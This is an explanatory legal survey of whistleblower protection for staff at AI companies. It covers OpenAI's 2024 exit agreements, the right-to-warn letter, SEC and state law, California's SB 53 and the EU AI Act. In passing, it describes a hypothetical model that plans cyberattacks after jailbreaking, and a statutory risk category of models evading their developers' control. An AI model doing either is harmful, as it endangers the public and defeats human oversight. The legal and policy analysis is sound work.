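# Legal scholars on AI whistleblowers, nondisclosure agreements and nondisparagement agreements

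## OpenAI's exit agreements and Lessig's case for a right to warn, 2024

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for doing this. These laws are poorly suited to the companies that train the most capable AI models, because much of what worries their staff breaks no law and staff have often signed contracts that stop them from talking. Legal writers turned to the problem after May 2024, when journalists revealed the terms of the exit agreements at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, represented some former OpenAI employees and argued for a "right to warn" the public. California has since passed a statute on the subject, and members of Congress have introduced bills.

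### Two kinds of contract, and the law that limits them

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to share specified confidential information. The definition in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, includes trade secrets, procedures and other internal matters. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise, even if the criticism uses no confidential information. An engineer would break an NDA by revealing an unpublished test result, and a nondisparagement agreement by writing that a company's published safety policy is weak.

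Whistleblower law, by contrast, protects some disclosures. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the core case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Firing that employee for making the report is retaliation, and the employee can sue or complain to an agency to seek money or reinstatement. Whether a report is a protected disclosure depends on what it says, who makes it and who receives it. The Government Accountability Office notes that the statutes generally require a report to government, not to the public or the press, and cover only certain industries or subjects. No general federal statute protects private-sector workers, but state statutes and court-made rules protect some of them, mostly when they report lawbreaking.

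### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign restrictive agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong co-written by Adam Scholl. One person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a non-profit, had no equity to lose. The threat to equity applied to people who worked there after 2019.

These departing employees generally received termination papers with a letter stating that anyone who held vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Vested units are equity the employee has already earned, and at OpenAI they were often worth millions of dollars. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over the employment. OpenAI's release also contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, a promise to keep its terms secret "now and forever",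 and a clause that made the signer liable for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days.

The secrecy clause kept former staff who had signed from explaining their silence, so outsiders could easily read it as a sign that they had no serious criticism to make. Scholl and his co-authors estimated that more than 500 people may have signed.

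How much the terms forbade is debatable. The post first described them as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause on "interference" was only meant to stop departing employees from stealing business relationships, and the response to him conceded that he might be right. One person who had signed recalled assuming that OpenAI could not possibly sue over a true and reasonable statement. But the text did bar "derogatory" statements made in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation, and a cautious person would not want to risk a lawsuit over what that covered.

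Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI in governance and safety work, mostly on forecasting, announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Even after refusing, he was not free to say everything, because he still owed OpenAI confidentiality under the agreement he had signed on joining.

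Kelsey Piper published the story in Vox on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Piper's second report cast doubt on that claim. According to Business Insider's summary, a document from April 2023 showed Altman's signature on the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and those papers included the power to claw equity back. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the passage, but it does show that the power was part of the company's founding documents and not just a line in a human resources template.

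OpenAI then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. The release emails varied. Some stated only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released the recipient only from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation provisions. One recipient noticed that the secrecy clause still seemed to forbid any mention of the release, and asked the company for permission before speaking. Another wondered whether an email could change an agreement that allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties. Only five people had publicly reported a release when Scholl and his co-authors compiled their list.

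Other companies had used similar terms. Anthropic began removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks in the January 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index for stating explicitly that its contracts cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. These commitments are company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any frontier developer could propose the same restrictive terms tomorrow.

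### Lessig and the letter of June 2024

Kokotajlo said that Lessig offered his services free of charge after the Vox story, and that he passed Lessig's name to former colleagues who felt the same way he did. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work, and had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents. When Gazetteer SF interviewed him in June 2024, he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, up from ten a week earlier. He said he wanted them to be free "to identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with".

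On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, which leaves staff among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections were no help, they wrote, because these "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

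1. No agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and no retaliation for such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
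4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest. The signatories wanted staff to be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed, but accepted that staff should try that process first once it did. One signatory, Saunders, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that an inadequate process might be a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can bury an embarrassing report. He also gave an example of how an employee could abuse a process, by filling in a whistleblower form about unrelated intellectual property in the hope that someone will leak it.

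AIWI reports that Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms in schools. He also used the podcast *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) to discuss the right's scope and whether anyone needed it. One objection to the fire alarm comparison is that a school can tolerate a few false alarms because each interrupts lessons for only a few minutes, whereas a mistaken public warning about an AI model could do a company lasting damage and reveal its secrets. The order of steps in the fourth principle partly addresses this objection, since a regulator or an expert body would hear most false alarms in private.

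Lessig's claim about existing law was narrower and concerned pay. He told Gazetteer SF that California treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot take wages back when someone leaves unless that person agrees to new terms. He also thought it "pretty clear" that OpenAI could not require people to sign a nondisparagement agreement to keep wages they had already earned. If he was right, Kokotajlo could have criticised OpenAI and kept his money, but the argument would not have affected the NDA he signed when he was hired. The point about wages may also be less secure than Lessig suggested. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn, when discussing the federal bills, that a court might regard the value of equity in a private company as speculative. OpenAI's retreat removed the most obvious occasion for a court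 to decide the question.

The NDA is arguably the larger obstacle. One former OpenAI employee, replying to Scholl's post, ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest deterrents to criticizing the labs on safety, along with informal pressure and researchers' wish to look neutral. The former employee added that the nondisparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information.

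Journalists soon noticed that the signatories gave few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was about this, and Casey Newton pressed Kokotajlo for examples on the podcast Hard Fork but got few. Kokotajlo blamed his confidentiality agreement, and also said that people can see the danger without OpenAI's secrets because the evidence is public. These two replies are in some tension. If public evidence is enough, the case for ending nondisparagement agreements is strong, but the case for letting staff publish confidential material is weaker.

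OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was considering both litigation and legislation. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) reported that in November 2024 he called for more direct government regulation, arguing that AI companies are ill-equipped to govern themselves. In April 2025, Fortune named him in connection with a filing by twelve former OpenAI employees who wanted to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. That lawsuit concerned OpenAI's structure and mission more than anyone's right to speak.

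### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

LawAI explains that under the American principle of freedom of contract, competent adults may sign away most rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts have sometimes refused to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on that ground. But nobody can be sure in advance whether a court will refuse, because the result depends on the state, the judge and the facts.

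OpenAI's exit agreement may also have been weak under general contract principles. A contributor to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online forum thread, argued that new terms bind only if each side gives something for them, and that OpenAI seemed to be offering departing employees what they already owned. The contributor had not seen the contracts and claimed no knowledge of California law, so the argument is tentative. But one person who had signed reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

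None of that helps much when an employee signs. Few people turn down a job over the hiring paperwork, and even fewer would risk their savings on a prediction of how a court will rule. LawAI adds that a cautious legal department will draft broadly to be safe, and that the broad wording will deter people from speaking even if the company doesn't intend to silence anyone.

NDAs also serve a legitimate purpose. LawAI observes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) simply by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure could also help hostile actors copy dangerous capabilities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has offered a compromise since 2016. It gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate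 a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures made to warn of a danger that is lawful.

The GAO report is the most official evidence on whether NDAs deter whistleblowers, but some readers overstate its strength. Two members of Congress, Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan, requested it. Between June 2024 and March 2026, GAO's staff studied documents and interviewed officials at four federal agencies: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Internal Revenue Service, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They also interviewed six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the six said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs discourage reports. Specialists explained that courts will probably not enforce a very broad NDA, but that employees may not know this and so stay quiet. Some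 also mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer who could tell them.

The most concrete evidence came from FTC officials, who reported that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate or limited what they said because of an NDA. Other NDAs required witnesses to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement, which gave the target of the investigation time to prepare its answers.

GAO chose its interviewees by judgement, not by sampling. It surveyed no employees, interviewed no AI company, and did not try to count the reports that NDAs suppress. GAO recorded that experienced people believe there is a chilling effect and that investigators have encountered it, which is weaker than Sayidali and colleagues' statement that GAO "found" one. The mechanism is plausible and the interviewees agree, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

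### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the July 2024 letter

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, addresses this deterrence directly. It prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement itself violates the rule, so the SEC can act even if the company has never sued anyone and no employee has tried to report.

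The SEC brought 11 cases under the rule over efforts to impede whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, its highest annual number. By November 2024 it had brought 32 such cases in all, compared with only five for retaliation. One of the 32 ended in an $18 million penalty. Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the SEC reported taking direct action against restrictive NDAs. It can seek penalties against companies and orders about their future conduct, but it cannot reinstate a dismissed employee.

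In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this body of law in a complaint to the SEC. According to the summary of their letter in Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before a disclosure to federal authorities, and made workers give up whistleblower awards. The SEC was a shrewd choice of forum because the rule applies to "any person", so OpenAI's lack of listed shares was no obvious defence, and because the complainants did not have to show that anyone had kept quiet.

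Five senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed the penalties for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, asked in August about the NDAs and any SEC investigation. In October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which states that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. Luskin notes that the company says it has corrected the agreements. According to AIWI, it is not public whether the SEC took any action. Even complete success at the SEC would have protected only communication with the agency about securities law. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon would first have to present that worry as a securities claim, such as one about misleading investors.

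### What labour law and state law forbid

The Department of Labor took a similar position in fiscal year 2024, when it described contract terms that bar workers from reporting unlawful conduct to the department as "not enforceable". OSHA, which is part of the department, will not approve the settlement of a retaliation complaint if the terms prevent future reports to government. Otherwise, it acts against a restrictive NDA only if an employer uses the NDA to retaliate.

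California goes further. Its general whistleblower statute forbids employers to adopt policies that stop staff from reporting violations of law. The state's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, also bans nondisparagement terms in exit agreements where they would prevent someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Nondisparagement clauses must state that the employee may still discuss harassment, discrimination or other conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A person leaving a San Francisco AI company can therefore speak about harassment there, whatever the exit papers contain, but the Act does not protect a warning that the company's next model is dangerous if the person can name no law that the danger breaks.

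## Why American law left lawful but dangerous conduct uncovered, and what SB 53 changed

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in American law with a hypothetical case. An AI company trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases. A routine safety test then shows that the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks after a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards). The evaluators think these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company is under pressure to release the model, so it adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to circumvent and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

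In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that the whistleblower would have any legal recourse. Most American whistleblower protections depend on the company having broken a law. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits after a disaster, but before one, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law.

### What the employee could invoke in 2025

LawAI describes the American protections as a patchwork of statutes and court-made rules. The parts most relevant to an AI employee are these:

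| Law | Who may use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector statutes, such as the Federal Railroad Safety Act | Workers in the named industry | Breaches of that industry's rules and, under some statutes, dangerous conditions | Usually the responsible authority |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal government staff | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A fairly wide range of recipients |
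| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Any employee in California | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Common-law claim for dismissal against public policy | Dismissed employees, on terms that vary by state | Matters that a clearly established public policy favours reporting | Varies by state |
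| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Anyone who discloses a trade secret | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer in confidence, or a court under seal |

Congress has passed whistleblower statutes for railways, food and other industries, but none for AI. Railway law protects workers who report hazardous conditions as well as lawbreaking. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it protects complaints to OSHA, which deal with dangers at work. Securities law could protect the employee if she reasonably believed that the company had committed fraud or broken an SEC rule, for example by misleading investors, but not if she could point only to the danger.

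The Whistleblower Protection Act contains the danger test she needs, but she doesn't work for the government. She might have a claim if her employer is a federal contractor. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that Congress extended the danger test to contractors in a 2013 pilot programme, which it made permanent in 2016. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It is unclear whether a researcher at one of these companies could use the contractor rules to report a danger in a commercial model. *Safety Features* also warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove, since experts disagree about the risks of powerful AI and when they might arise.

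LawAI considers California's section 1102.5 the most important existing protection, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has violated a law or regulation, so an employee can be mistaken and still be protected, but she must have some law in mind. California does protect reports of some lawful dangers. Its health care whistleblower law covers reports of unsafe patient care, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and a staff notice from CSU Dominguez Hills, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists unsafe working conditions alongside lawbreaking. A technician would therefore be protected for reporting faulty wiring in a data centre, but not for reporting a lawful model that threatens people outside it.

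The common-law claim is the hardest to predict. Courts typically forbid employers to fire people for reasons that offend a clearly established public policy, and they often protect reports that improve public safety. But LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict what a particular court will do. Gantt, a Harvard law student, thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might well win, but adds that people need to know they won't be fired in the first place.

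The company could also sue the employee for handing over the test results, which may well be trade secrets. Section 1102.5 may not help, because FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows an exception for trade secret information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity from liability under both state and federal trade secret law, but only if she is reporting a suspected violation. It doesn't stop the company from firing her.

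### How the misleading statements alter the answer

The employee may be better protected if she reports the company's false account of its tests than if she reports the danger itself. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, so if she reasonably believes that the company deceived its customers about the model's safety, she can report a suspected violation of a federal statute. Section 1102.5 would then protect her report, and the trade secret immunity would probably cover the documents that support it.

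Bullock and Arnold include the misrepresentation in their example and are still uncertain whether the company broke the law. They are right to be cautious, because the company could argue that a general assurance of safety is only an opinion, or that no customer relied on it. But the employee would have a much better case than one whose company released the same model and said nothing about the tests. Under the law in 2025, a company could therefore reduce the risk of a protected disclosure by not commenting on a model's safety.

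Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, had already seen the potential of the federal immunity in 2019. Her UCLA Law Review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses algorithms that discriminate, for example in hiring or criminal sentencing. Companies often refuse to let outsiders examine such software because they regard the code as a trade secret, and outsiders can't check whether it qualifies as one without examining it.

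Katyal argued that employees could get around this obstacle. Under the 2016 Act, they can show code to an official or a lawyer, who must keep it confidential, so regulators can investigate without revealing the secret to competitors. She also thought the phrase "violation of law" was broad enough to include deceptive practices under the FTC Act. To show how much insiders matter, she cited figures showing that nearly 40% of fraud cases were first detected through employee tips, compared with 16.5% through internal audits.

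She also listed several weaknesses. Code by itself reveals little about how a system will behave, and employees often can't tell whether a practice is illegal. Companies might respond to the immunity by giving access only to their most loyal staff. Some employees might take far more than they need. In a case under another whistleblower law, a court said the policy did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. Her proposal works best where the harm is already illegal, as discrimination often is, and less well for a researcher who fears a cyberattack that no one has yet carried out.

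### Illinois and New York already protect reports of danger

The employee's position would be much stronger if she worked in Chicago or New York City, because the Illinois and New York statutes both protect reports of lawful but dangerous conduct. Each of LawAI's two studies contrasts California with only one of these states.

Illinois's *Whistleblower Act*, as amended from January 2025, protects an employee who reports her employer's conduct in the "good faith belief" that it poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. If the employer retaliates, a court can order reinstatement, back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in damages and a $10,000 penalty payable to her. The Act also bans rules and policies that stop employees from reporting lawbreaking to the government,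 but that ban doesn't mention contracts or reports of danger.

New York's Labor Law section 740, in the version on Ithaca College's website, applies where an employee "reasonably believes" that the employer's conduct poses such a danger to public health or safety. This test is slightly stricter than good faith, because an honest but unreasonable belief would not qualify. The employee may report to a supervisor or a public body. The law used to be much narrower. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), a New York appeals court required proof of an actual violation that also created a danger. The current wording treats a violation and a danger as alternatives.

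Both statutes apply across industries, and neither sets a minimum number of deaths. The cyberattack report would probably meet both tests, because the employee has test results and can describe the harm. A general fear that future models will escape human control might not be specific enough.

*Filling the A.I. Gap*, a student note by Kiefer (2025) in a University of Arizona law journal, uses the term "A.I. Gap" for the lack of protection for employees who expose practices that are unsafe but not explicitly illegal. Kiefer argues that the Dodd-Frank Act, the False Claims Act and European law all fail to protect these employees, and that companies use NDAs to suppress dissent. She proposes redefining whistleblowing to include reports of risk and creating confidential, independent reporting channels. Her diagnosis fits federal law and California law before 2026, but the Illinois and New York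 statutes show that the gap was never nationwide and that a legislature can close much of it without writing a law about AI.

### The California Report

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its short section on whistleblowers points out that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a risk without breaking any law. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports, perhaps by borrowing the "good faith" reporting standard from cybersecurity.

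The panel was less definite about contractors. It wrote that wider coverage might improve accountability but would cost more, since companies would need more reporting channels. In a footnote it called NDAs and their enforcement "essential considerations" but deliberately did not address either. The San Francisco Public Press later reported that the panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, though the report's wording is closer to a list of options.

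### What SB 53 provides

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the law's whistleblower protections would start on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026), Gantt wrote that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Gantt expected more companies to cross the thresholds soon.

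Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" may report a danger, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by loss of control of a model, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights. It could also be read to cover only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which reading is right. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often use them to test models.

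For SB 53 to protect a report of danger, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count.

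Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or the public as recipients.

**The internal channel.** A large frontier developer must offer covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for this channel and for the duty to inform staff of their rights. LawAI sees two weaknesses. The Act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and identification may be easy if only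 a few people can use the channel. Also, an employee may use the channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the law protects, or from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. LawAI had criticised an earlier draft for covering only rules, regulations and policies, which might have left out individual NDAs. The enacted wording fixes this. But it would not have resolved the main complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements, because a promise not to criticise the company in public doesn't prevent a report to the Attorney General.

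An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary order to stop the retaliation, and that order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can award her legal fees. The state's own penalty is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of the Act's transparency rules. LawAI considers the $10,000 penalty far too small to deter a large company.

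Besides these provisions, SB 53 created new legal duties. Large frontier developers must now publish a safety framework and comply with it, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The conduct in the California Report's example, a company ignoring its own safety policy, is therefore now a violation, at least for the largest developers. Section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, so it covers an engineer with no safety role who reports such a violation.

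The danger in the cyberattack example probably falls outside SB 53. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold, and LawAI reads the Act as excluding any attack that a human directs, whatever its scale. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company could reply that this danger was never a catastrophic risk. The employee's best argument would be that a large developer had lied about complying with its framework or had failed to follow it. That argument depends on what the company promised, so employees have less to report if the framework is vague.

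### Critics of the law and the case for a narrow one

The San Francisco Public Press has made the most detailed case that SB 53's whistleblower protections are largely an illusion. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors and board members as well as employees. After amendments in early September 2025, only staff in safety roles were protected for reporting dangers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and the legislature withheld records of his office's communications.

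Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The statute covers a "foreseeable and material risk", so a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The newspaper reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. It seems to have read the list of critical safety incidents, which helps to define who is covered, as a list of what they may report. Another clause stops a fall in a company's share price from counting towards the $1 billion threshold, but the newspaper described it as a limit on what whistleblowers can recover. An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so Rosenberg's comparison to a crystal ball overstates the requirement.

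The criticism of the threshold is stronger. LawAI observes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report, whereas New York's law can cover serious harm to one person. AI risks are new and hard to quantify, so an employee may not know whether the risk she sees meets the threshold. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes. That could be a substantial and specific danger to public health, but it would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

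Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defends the narrower version. He said that if too many people have these protections, more people might use them unfairly, and that the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. Politics also favored a narrower bill, because Newsom had vetoed the broader SB 1047 a year earlier. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

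The trade secret argument is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. SB 53 already keeps reports away from the press and exempts them from public records requests. The Attorney General must also strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. Given those safeguards, it is hard to see why a contractor who tests models for biological risks should have less protection than an employee doing the same work. The political argument is harder to judge. Bullock and Arnold noted that even some libertarian-minded commentators, including Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to SB 53 before the September amendments. That suggests a broader version might have passed, but nobody outside the negotiations knows what Newsom would have signed.

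A protected disclosure may also result in no action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should give the first official indication of how often they use the law.

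## The EU AI Act's whistleblower rules, 2025 to 2026

The European Union has no separate whistleblower law for AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, deals with whistleblowing in one sentence, Article 87. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The 2019 Directive sets out who may report, to whom, and with what protection, and also covers areas such as financial services, food safety and nuclear safety. It is addressed to the member states, so an employee who loses her job for reporting would normally sue under the national law that implements it.

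### Who may report, and to whom

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for the report, and anyone who helps the whistleblower in confidence. A contractor who tests models for biological risks, whom SB 53 does not cover, has the same rights under the directive as an employee.

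A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules in question, or that defeats their object or purpose. An employee can therefore report a company that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. She can report on a reasonable suspicion, including of a breach that has not yet happened but is "very likely to occur". To be protected, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. If she does, she stays protected even if an investigation later finds no breach.

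Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Each member state must designate authorities to receive reports. These authorities have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An employee may go straight to an authority without telling her employer. Member states choose whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously is still protected if the company later identifies her.

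The conditions for going public are narrower. An employee may do so if she has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. An internal complaint that her employer ignored is not enough. She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company. This is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 open letter, except that the danger must also be a breach.

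### NDAs, trade secrets and the burden of proof

The Directive deals with contracts more thoroughly than any of the American laws on AI staff. A person who makes a protected disclosure does not break any restriction on sharing information, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No agreement, policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, can waive her rights. The same rule makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret, even publicly if the disclosure meets the conditions above, whereas the American Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only confidential disclosures. An employee remains liable if she committed a separate crime to get the information, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

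If OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements had fallen under these rules, the company could not have used them against a former employee who reported a breach to a regulator. Cancelling her vested equity because of the report would probably have been retaliation, since the Directive lists financial loss among the forbidden measures. But the Directive would not have released her from a promise not to criticise lawful conduct.

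In court, the employee need only show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel. People with a professional connection to a model provider can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, even when answering the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen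 whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes the channel as the world's first whistleblowing tool to specialise in AI. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Initiative disclosed that it had given limited advice on the channel's policies and acknowledged that it could not verify these protections in practice.

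An individual who wants to report a dangerous model has no real substitute for the tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares it with two complaint channels that require complainants to give their names. The general complaint form does not cover breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The other channel accepts complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model.

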